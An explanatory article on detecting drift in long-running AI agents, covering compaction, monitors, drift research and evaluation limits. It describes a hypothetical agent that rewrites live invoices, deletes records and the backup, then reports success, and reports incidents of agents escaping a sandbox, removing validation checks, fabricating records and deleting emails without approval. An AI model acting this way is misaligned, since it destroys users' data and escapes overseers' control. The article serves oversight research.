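# Monitoring long-running AI agents at every step: detecting drift before it is irrecoverable

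## Agent loops, monitors and the problem of drift

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file, querying a database or sending a message, and the surrounding software carries them out. People now give agents tasks that take hundreds or thousands of actions, most of which nobody watches. Over that many actions, an agent that started out correctly can depart from the task and the limits its user set, which is called drift. A monitor is a separate system that reads the agent's work as it happens and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The alarm is most useful while someone can still correct the work, and some actions on a database or a mail server cannot be undone.

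### The agent loop

An AI agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user writes an instruction. The software joins it to standing material (a list of tools, the permissions, the folder the agent is working in) and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. One pass through the loop is a step, which includes the model's reasoning, one action and its result. All the steps on one task make up a run, which papers often call a trajectory.

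In this design the model keeps nothing between steps. It works only from its context, the text that the software sends it, which grows with every step. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A live monitor has access only to the run's prefix, the part that has happened so far.

The growth has a limit because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) it can handle at once. Quality declines before the context reaches that limit. Isabella He (2026) notes in *Context engineering*, a developer guide on Anthropic's site, that models recall material less accurately as the context fills up. The usual remedy is context compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary and the agent continues from there.

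Suppose each step of a 1,000-step run adds 1,500 tokens of reasoning, command and output, for a total of 1.5 million. Anthropic's default setting triggers compaction at 150,000 tokens, so the first compaction comes at about step 100. If each summary takes up 5,000 tokens, the run will have about ten compactions, and each one after the first also condenses the previous summary. Isabella He calls the process lossy by design and warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later.

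Where the user puts a rule therefore affects whether it survives compaction intact. The guide's sample program sends the standing instructions, or system prompt, with every call and compacts only the messages that follow. It therefore keeps a prohibition in the system prompt word for word, but the summary may change or omit one in the user's opening message.

Many agents also save context space with memory and subagents, both of which matter for monitoring. Memory consists of notes that the agent writes to files outside the context and reads back after a compaction or in a new session. Subagents are agents that each take on a piece of the task in a fresh context. According to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), a digest of Anthropic's advice, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. A subagent has only the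 rules that the lead agent passed on to it, and a monitor that reads only the lead agent's context sees just the summary of the subagent's work.

### How long runs have become

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can do in one run is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour, and the paper finds that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

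The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The scale is also uneven, as Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

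Test tasks are also more clearly defined than ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. A 27-hour horizon and a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks can both be right, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a company's own research tasks often have neither quality.

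A time horizon does not measure how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Direct measurements of running time are scarcer and older. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, the median stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's reply lasts about 45 seconds. The Decoder reports from the same study that the longest one in a thousand of these stretches went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Bolin says an agent might well make hundreds of tool calls between one user message and the next.

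A run of 1,000 steps is therefore long by present standards, but not extreme. At 20 seconds a step, it takes about five and a half hours. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, that equals about 22 hours of skilled labour, which is within the range METR now measures.

### A database migration

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its customer database to a new system, and gives it about 1,000 steps. The opening message tells the agent not to alter the billing records, and prohibits nothing else. The agent needs access to those records to copy them, but every invoice must be the same in the new system.

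At step 180 the agent finds that the new system rejects 340 old invoices because their customer numbers match no current customer. It notes the problem and moves on to other tables. By step 400 it has migrated everything else, and its context has been compacted four times. The summary now has a line about keeping billing data intact. The agent reasons that filling in a missing customer number leaves the substance of an invoice intact, and it tries a repair script on a scratch copy, where the script works. At step 560 it reasons that the migration requires a clean load and runs the same script on the live billing table. A few invoices still fail, and at step 640 it deletes them as leftovers from a test. At step 700 the disk is nearly full, so it deletes the old backup, after which nobody can restore the original invoices. At step 1,000 it correctly reports that the migration is complete and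 that all tests pass.

No single step here looks like sabotage, since engineers routinely test repairs on scratch copies and clear out old backups. But the prohibition began as a limit on how the agent could finish the migration, and by step 560 the agent treats finishing the migration as a reason to set the prohibition aside. The onset of drift is the step at which it begins, or at which the agent makes the error that decides the outcome. In this run the onset is step 400, because every later change to the invoices depends on how the agent interpreted the rule at that step. The loosened summary is one plausible cause of such an interpretation, and researchers have measured several other forms of drift.

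The company could restrict its agent's access instead of monitoring it, but that probably wouldn't be enough. The software team at Amp takes roughly this approach: its agent can release software, read logs and send emails but, as Ball describes it in *Joy & Curiosity #105*, cannot write to the database. The company's agent has to write to databases to do its job. The company could still make the original billing table read-only, or compare every invoice before and after, and it should. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, accept that such constraints matter but argue that they work only against failures that somebody predicted. That seems right, because protecting the billing table doesn't protect the mailing list or the audit log, and nobody could list everything an agent must leave alone in a real company.

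### What a monitor can read

The most accessible material for a monitor is the agent's actions and their results, such as the command that ran at step 560 and the database's reply that 340 rows had changed. A monitor may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. In the migration, the first sign of drift appears in this reasoning, where the agent reinterprets the rule at step 400, while the action at that step touches only a scratch copy. A third source is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes internally for every token it reads or writes. A human can't make sense of them by reading them, but an activation probe, a small classifier trained on examples, can check them for a pattern that tends to accompany a particular kind of conduct.

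The monitor can be as simple as a rule that searches commands for the word "invoice". It can also be a reviewer model (often called an "LLM judge"), which is a second language model that reads the run and judges it.

How much of this material a monitor can read depends on who operates it. In the data format that Bolin prints, a Codex customer receives every command and its output in full. The reasoning arrives as a short summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Automatic compaction also produces an encrypted block, so a customer's monitor can keep a copy of the first hundred steps but cannot inspect what the agent carries forward from them. Activations stay with the company that runs the model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read all of this material.

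### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most monitors reduce what they read to a score. For example, a monitor might give each step of the migration a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for more suspicious steps. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.8, and the monitor raises an alarm at any step that scores above it. Step 560, where the script changes the live billing table, scores 0.9, and the alarm is correct. Step 230, where the agent only counts the rows in that table, scores 0.85, which is a false alarm. Step 400 is a miss because it scores 0.35 and the monitor raises no alarm.

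A threshold of 0.3 would have caught step 400 but would also have raised more false alarms. If 1% of harmless steps score above the threshold, a run of 1,000 harmless steps sets off about ten alarms, so a false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per step or per run. Somebody also has to investigate each alarm. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

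Researchers commonly compare monitors without fixing a threshold by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, where a case may be a step or a whole run. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the three bad steps at 400, 560 and 640 score 0.35, 0.9 and 0.6, and four harmless steps score 0.85, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad step scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one bad and one harmless step, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

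If a second monitor swaps two of those scores, giving step 400 a 0.9 and step 560 a 0.35, its AUROC is still 0.83. But with the threshold at 0.8, the second monitor detects the drift before the agent has changed any live invoices, while the first detects it 160 steps later, when the damage is under way. AUROC measures how well a monitor separates bad steps from good ones, but not how early it detects the drift.

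There is little time to catch drift before it becomes irrecoverable. In the migration, drift begins at step 400 and the backup is lost at step 700, which is 100 minutes later at 20 seconds a step. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A person reading every step could not keep up, because at 30 seconds a step they would need more than eight hours to review a run that lasts five and a half.

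A reviewer model is faster, but if it reread the whole prefix at every step, it would process about 750 million tokens over the run, 500 times as many as the agent's steps contain. Reusing earlier computation can reduce this work, though the later prefixes may not fit in the reviewer's context window. For some purposes, checking can take much less compute. Anthropic cut the extra compute used by the classifiers that screen its models' outputs for policy violations from 23% to about 1%, by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the light check flags. However, those classifiers look for forbidden content, and step 400 of the migration contains none.

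A measurement taken at every step must use little compute and give warning while correction is still possible. In the migration, it would have to respond to something already present at step 400 or soon after, and set off an alarm far enough ahead of step 700 for someone to stop the agent. It would also have to raise few enough false alarms during the harmless steps that the operator still takes a real one seriously.

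## Forms of drift and how they have been measured

A monitor needs a stated target, because an agent can drift in one respect but not in another. In the migration, the agent keeps its goal and is still moving the database at step 1,000, but it has lost a constraint, the rule about billing records. A monitor that checked at every step only whether the agent was still working on the migration would detect no drift, even when the agent deleted invoices.

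### Goal, constraint, manner and error

Goal drift occurs when an agent starts to pursue something other than its task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, often through actions that each look reasonable. The migration agent would show goal drift if it spent 500 steps tuning the speed of the new database. In constraint drift, the agent keeps working on its task but stops respecting a limit on how it may do it. Persona drift is a change in the agent's manner, as when an agent that began with cautious, impersonal answers starts to volunteer opinions. All three happen within a run, unlike the drift that can build up as developers repeatedly modify a system.

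An agent can also break a rule by mistake while still trying to follow it, and its actions alone may not show whether it erred or drifted. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 requests in a row, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. One rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini broke it in none of its runs at first and in all of them by the ninth request, and a reviewer model that looked only for deliberate violations found the same trend. In another test, without the opposing comments, two models also broke their rule more often over time, but the reviewer found no matching rise in deliberate violations. Saebo and colleagues think those agents may have failed to follow the instruction rather than chosen to break it. Both kinds of violation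 do the same damage, but an agent that has reinterpreted a rule will probably break it again, so drift is more useful to detect early.

An agent can also drift by failing to act. Suppose the company had told its agent to report every invoice that would not load. The agent would have broken that instruction when it noted the problem at step 180 and moved on. A monitor that scores only commands would have missed the violation, because the agent ran no suspicious command.

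### What to compare the agent with

Agents have to refine their tasks as they go. Instructions for a migration, for example, are unlikely to mention invoices whose customers no longer exist, so the agent has to decide what to do with them. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, separate two questions about such decisions: whether someone with authority approved the agent's objective, and whether each action serves that objective and stays within its scope. In one of their examples, a support agent investigating a failed login may look up the account's settings but may not rewrite password rules for the whole organisation. In another, an agent that clears a full disk by deleting the production database is still pursuing its authorised objective, but the objective does not permit that action. Step 700 of the migration, where the agent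 deletes the backup to free up space, is much the same case.

Answering either question requires knowing who authorised the action, because its content is not enough. Siu and colleagues examined 45 actions that two security benchmarks treat as attacks, and for every one they could construct an ordinary situation in which a legitimate user would ask for it. The reference point for drift should therefore be the original instruction plus any changes an authorised person has since made. If the user writes at step 300 that test invoices may be removed, the reference point changes at that step, but it doesn't change if the agent reaches the same conclusion alone.

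The monitor also needs its own copy of this reference. By step 400 the agent's summary contains only the instruction to keep billing data intact, so a monitor that compared the repair script with the summary would detect little wrong.

Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that GPT-5 mini strayed from its goal under one prompt but followed it consistently once the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve that goal. The first prompt may have been too ambiguous for the model, or the model may have interpreted it in line with its existing tendencies. "Do not alter the billing records" is slightly ambiguous in the same way, since an agent could treat filling in a blank field as altering nothing. The user can clarify the instruction in one sentence, but only if someone asks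 them to.

### A formal definition

The comparison with a reference can be made exact. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, define drift at turn t as the distance between two probability distributions. Given the conversation so far, the model under test assigns a probability qₜ(y) to each possible continuation y, and a reference model that still follows the goal assigns it pₜ(y). The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one from the other:

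Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) · log( qₜ(y) / pₜ(y) ), summed over all continuations y.

Dₜ is zero when the two models predict the same behaviour, and large when the tested model assigns high probability to continuations that are unlikely under the reference. Suppose that at step 400 the reference would report the faulty invoices with probability 0.9 and write a repair script with probability 0.1, while the drifting agent would do so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, Dₜ is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36.

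In practice, Dongre and colleagues compare token probabilities, with GPT-4.1 as the reference. This picks up every difference between two models, including differences in vocabulary. On a rewriting task, Dₜ was around 17.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and around 0.7 for GPT-4.1 itself, and much of that gap probably has nothing to do with drift. A monitor would therefore have to watch for changes in Dₜ during a run. It would also need some measure of how serious each difference is, because the formula doesn't weight a deleted invoice more heavily than an unusual synonym.

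To remove the difference between models, a company could make the reference a second copy of its agent's model with the original instruction restored. But the reference reads the same history as the agent, so the definition works only if a model can read a record of drift without drifting too.

### Experiments on losing the goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard experiment on goal drift. An agent manages a simulated investment fund with an assigned goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Each step is one quarter of trading. News articles and emails from stakeholders encourage the agent to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but never order it to switch. Every stock serves one goal or the other, so researchers can score drift from the trades alone.

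Two scores, each from 0 to 1, measure drift. Drift through action is the fall in the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks serving its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in those stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the excess share of the final portfolio that remains in stocks the agent should have sold. The results cover 20 random seeds per setting.

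With a prompt that only stated the goal, 30 steps of pressure produced action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only", reduced drift significantly for every model. The forceful prompt was less effective when the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step, for up to 64 quarters, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks but held on to the wrong ones, so monitoring only its purchases would have revealed almost no drift.

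Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction was not enough to produce it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of these strings. They attribute the drift to agents imitating the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

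These models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare later ones. Menon and colleagues reran it on models from 2025, since superseded too, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and gave its entire history to a newer model for another ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the harder version with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell what GPT-4o mini had bought.

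In a simulated emergency room, most of the same models recovered well, so whether a model inherits drift depends on the setting. Inherited drift still matters in practice because a company may switch models halfway through a run or resume an old session. If the company handed the migration to a stronger model at step 600, that model's context would include 200 steps in which repairing invoices was normal. A reference model in Dongre's definition would also be given those steps, and could drift along with the agent it is used to measure.

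### Rules that drop out of the context

Constraint drift is better documented than goal drift in recent models. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 1,800 runs of simulated office and engineering tasks, and counted a violation only if a forbidden action took effect. The study varied whether the rule was still in the agent's context and whether the software offered a way to break it. Violations occurred in 55% of runs when the rule was missing and a forbidden action was available. The figure was 9% when the rule was present and zero when no forbidden action was available. Urgency in the prompt made only a small difference.

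In ten other kinds of task, all with urgent prompts, the violation rate was 62% without the rule and zero in 250 runs with it. Compaction did not raise the violation rate when the summary kept the rule, but when the summary omitted it, violations occurred in 87% of runs. In one task, a dataset migration, the forbidden action was purging a recovery snapshot, which is similar to what the agent does at step 700.

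The researchers removed the rules deliberately, so these rates describe what happens after a rule is lost, not how often rules are lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction in real coding sessions preserves about 81% of users' constraints, but drops instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover a description of the product from its own files, but those files don't record prohibitions. In the migration, the new table layout is on disk, but the rule about billing records was only in the opening message. Lost rules don't explain every violation, since agents in the same study's benchmark runs began to cheat before the first compaction.

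*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) links the loss of an instruction during compaction to unapproved actions by an email agent. In the test, a user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight model, to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. The compacted summary kept the instruction to wait in 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

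Prohibitions can also weaken while they are still in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a set of formatting rules and a long debugging conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, and a fourth, Gemma 4 31B, did not. It has not been tested whether more serious prohibitions fade in this way. If they do, a monitor can't infer from an agent's careful logging and punctual status reports that it is still obeying its prohibitions.

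### Changes of manner

The largest study of persona drift is the benchmark that Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *ContextEcho*. They copied the context of a real 9,643-step coding session at 12 points. They asked each copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and then discarded it, so the questions could not affect the session. A reviewer model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the score after the real session.

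Of 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Most were reading a session that another model had produced, so the result reflects how models respond to a long coding history rather than how they change over their own. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had about the same effect. The average gap is also uncertain, because five reviewer models disagreed about whether it was positive or negative in a wider set of 57 sessions. Differences between models were more stable. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

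Compaction made almost no difference to manner. The gap changed by an average of −0.03 across 169 compactions, so monitoring manner would probably not detect a compaction that had removed the rule about billing records. A reminder of about 78 tokens raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, but it described the model as an AI without aesthetic preferences, which comes close to supplying the answers. On strict formatting tasks that the reminder did not mention, the reminder raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, but an unrelated exchange about unit conversion raised it to 89%. These gains are therefore weak evidence that a reminder would bring an agent back to its instructions.

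A model's manner is a doubtful guide to what it does. When Ding and colleagues had models continue the coding work, the real history if anything made their tool calls more accurate, because it contained useful details of the task.

### Losing track of what the goal refers to

An agent can remember its goal and still apply it to the wrong thing. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, calls this binding drift, and calls losing the goal itself commitment drift. At step 640 of the migration, the agent deletes real invoices because it believes they are left over from a test. It could make this mistake even with the original rule still in its context, because the mistake is about which rows are billing records.

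To separate the two, Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games in which ordinary code stored the current plan and kept the model to it. With the store switched off, the agent abandoned the plan it would otherwise have followed at essentially every step. The abandonment score rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while the score for acting on the wrong object stayed at 0.00. This shows that an agent can lose its commitments without confusing its objects. The reverse remains unproven, because code also matched actions to objects, so the model could not get that wrong. The evidence is also thin, with three runs per condition on one game and no level completed in 52 runs overall.

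This distinction is a reason not to rely on asking the agent now and then what its goal is, even though that check is easy to run. Arike and colleagues found that the older models they tested gave answers that matched their conduct fairly well, but most of the newer models that inherited a drifted portfolio identified the correct goal and failed to act on it.

### Whether drift accumulates or settles

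On one view, drift grows with the length of a run because an agent's outputs become its later inputs, so small errors or habits compound (*Agent Drift*, 2026). The clearest measurements are of repeated compaction. In a simulation reported in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), 91% of a project's constraints survived one compaction intact, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The lost constraints tended to be replaced by sensible defaults, such as the current version of Python instead of the older one the project required, so the losses would be easy to overlook. The migration agent has been through four compactions by step 400.

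Dongre and colleagues argue instead that drift levels off. They model the divergence at the next turn as Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ, where g is the systematic part of the change, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative when divergence is large, divergence fluctuates around an equilibrium D*. They fit a line, a + b·Dₜ, to the change at each turn and estimate D* as the point where the line crosses zero, −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

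The fits are weaker evidence than they look. Without reminders, the slopes lie between about −1.0 and −1.4, but random scatter around a fixed level would give a slope of −1 even with no restoring force. For Llama 3.1 70B, reminders raised the estimated equilibrium on the same task from 14.8 to 15.7. The runs also lasted only about eight to ten turns and used small, older open models. They show that divergence did not climb over a short conversation, but they don't establish whether it would climb over 1,000 steps.

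The long sessions in ContextEcho are better evidence of settling. None of the 57 showed a clear upward trend. When Ding and colleagues sampled the early steps of one session more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no measurable gap at step 5 and a gap of 0.68 by step 25, close to its average for the whole session. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, likewise found that 20-turn debates between copies of a model end in a bounded region characteristic of that model. However, these regions lie away from the common starting point, so a model that has settled may not be close to where it began.

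Both views can be right because they rest on different measurements. An agent's manner seems to adjust quickly to the kind of text in its context and then stabilize. Constraints disappear at particular moments, and these losses add up because a rule that has dropped out of the summary stays out unless something restores it.

Drift can do growing damage even when its level is stable. If an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, 63% of 1,000-step runs will contain at least one violation. A monitor that only flags a rising trend would miss this, and so would one that uses the agent's first hundred steps as its baseline for normal behaviour, if the change had already happened by step 25.

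## How an online signal differs from an offline evaluation

Most of the drift experiments described so far are offline evaluations, in which researchers set the task in advance, let the run finish and then scored it. The company migrating its database needs an online signal, which a program computes from the prefix while the agent is still working. Both can use the same reviewer model or activation probe, but the conditions differ enough that a good offline result may not carry over to a live run.

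### Scoring a run that has not finished

A reviewer with the full record of the migration can read step 560, where the script changes live invoices, and conclude that the trouble began at step 400. At step 400 itself, the record ends with a script that worked on a scratch copy. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, a study of early warnings of failure, write this restriction as a formula. If q is the task and cₖ is the action and result at step k, the monitor's score at step t is

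rₜ = f(q, c₁, …, cₜ),

which estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored reviewer models from 0 to 100 on how well they told safe agent records from unsafe ones, in which the agent had made a dangerous mistake without any attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 in the offline condition, with full records, but 64 in the online condition, where the unsafe records stopped just after the first risky action. It tended to call these shortened records safe. The size of the drop is uncertain because the share of safe records differed between the two tests. The records also averaged only 24 steps.

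A live monitor has no outcome labels. At step 400, no label shows whether the repair script is harmless, so the company cannot compute an AUROC or count the monitor's misses during the run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) notes that the monitor has only an approximate signal, such as a classifier's estimate of whether the output is safe.

Developers can train such a monitor on how past runs ended, as Huang and colleagues did, but a run can drift and still end well. They checked 265 customer-service runs that a benchmark counted as successes and found that 21 broke at least one of five rules about tool use. The migration would mislead a monitor in the same way, because all tests pass at step 1,000 and the training data would link the altered invoices to success.

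Time and compute also limit a live monitor. An offline reviewer can spend an hour on the migration and read the record three times, whereas a live monitor must run 1,000 times, with about 20 seconds per step to keep up. Signals that need less compute can be much weaker. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's solutions to maths problems, first with a separate verifier model and then with the probabilities the model had already assigned to its own words. When they allowed false alarms on 30% of correct solutions, the verifier detected over 90% of the wrong ones and the probabilities detected about half. A monitor that uses more compute is not always better, though. A small network that Huang and colleagues trained for the purpose far outperformed a general reviewer model called at every step.

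An offline evaluation often gives a run a single score, but the live monitor scores the migration 1,000 times, and any of those scores can set off a false alarm. Scores may also change systematically as a run goes on, so a threshold that suits step 10 may be wrong at step 900, when the agent is working from a summary of earlier summaries.

The company must choose that threshold using earlier runs, called calibration data. Schirmer and colleagues give methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms, but the guarantee relies on the calibration runs and live runs being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the statistics. If the calibration runs were 50-step migrations with no faulty invoices or compaction, they don't represent conditions at step 400 of a live run, and the guarantee may not hold there.

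### Acting on the signal changes the run

An online signal can change the run it measures, unlike an offline evaluation, which scores a finished record. An alarm at step 400 may lead the software to undo the agent's last action or add a warning to its context, which changes the rest of the run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this effect by running agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor that intervened when it predicted failure. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, but on a set of questions that required several searches, its interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%, while another agent's rate stayed at 70%.

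Let p be the share of runs that fail without the monitor, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d,

so intervening raises the success rate only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a household simulation where the agent failed about 89% of the time, a 50-task pilot put r at 12% and d at 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and intervention did help, by 2.8 percentage points in the full test. If the migration agent fails in 10% of runs, and alarms rescue half of those but spoil 10% of the good ones, the success rate falls by four points.

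These agents took at most 15 actions, and nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, so the figures may not apply to a 1,000-step run. The formula also treats all failures as equally bad. The company would lose a day to a spoiled migration, but it cannot replace lost invoices, so to protect them it might sensibly accept a monitor that lowers the success rate.

Intervention also hides what the agent would have done. If the company stops the agent at step 400, nobody learns whether it would have run the script on the live table. OpenAI notes in its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment that its own safeguards similarly limit what it can learn about how its models would act without them.

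### What offline evaluation does well

Fixed tests give every model the same tasks, so a developer can compare models and notice when a new one is worse. OpenAI says its tests for GPT-6.2 cover whether agents bypass explicit refusals, conceal obstacles from users or take destructive actions. OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which alter a task or its environment and adjust their next attempt based on how the model responds. They have found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Either action would be a serious incident on a live billing table but would do no harm on a copy. The company migrating its billing data could likewise rehearse the migration 50 times on a copied database containing faulty invoices.

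OpenAI supplements these tests by monitoring real use, which includes tasks that nobody thought to test. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. This is the opposite of the migration agent's mistake, which is to read its rule too narrowly.

Offline work can also estimate how often a failure will occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its estimated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, however, the estimates were no better overall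 than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and one was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce real conditions closely enough. The method tests one reply at a time, so it would not show how an agent's interpretation of a rule changes over 400 steps.

### How evaluations expire

A fixed test covers the failures its designers had in mind, and longer runs produce new ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. The model had been told to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed a benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into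 new tests and added a monitor that reads the whole run. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity. The replays were few, though, and the model did not necessarily repeat its original behaviour.

A test also loses value if the model recognises it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that such a model may behave better because it is being examined, or worse because it assumes that nothing real is at stake. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test. In the migration, a capable agent could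 suspect that the 340 conveniently broken invoices were a test.

OpenAI's results show that it is hard to predict whether an offline evaluation will make a model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often engage in metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. A live monitor avoids part of this problem because it reads real work, but metagaming can also occur in deployment.

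An evaluation can also go out of date if the system keeps learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that testing before release works because developers freeze the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so users get the same model that evaluators tested. In the article's hypothetical example, a coding assistant's weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. If users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, the assistant gradually refuses less, and after six months the original test of its refusals no longer describes its behavior. The article suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from its tested state, but notes that nobody has fully developed a way to do this.

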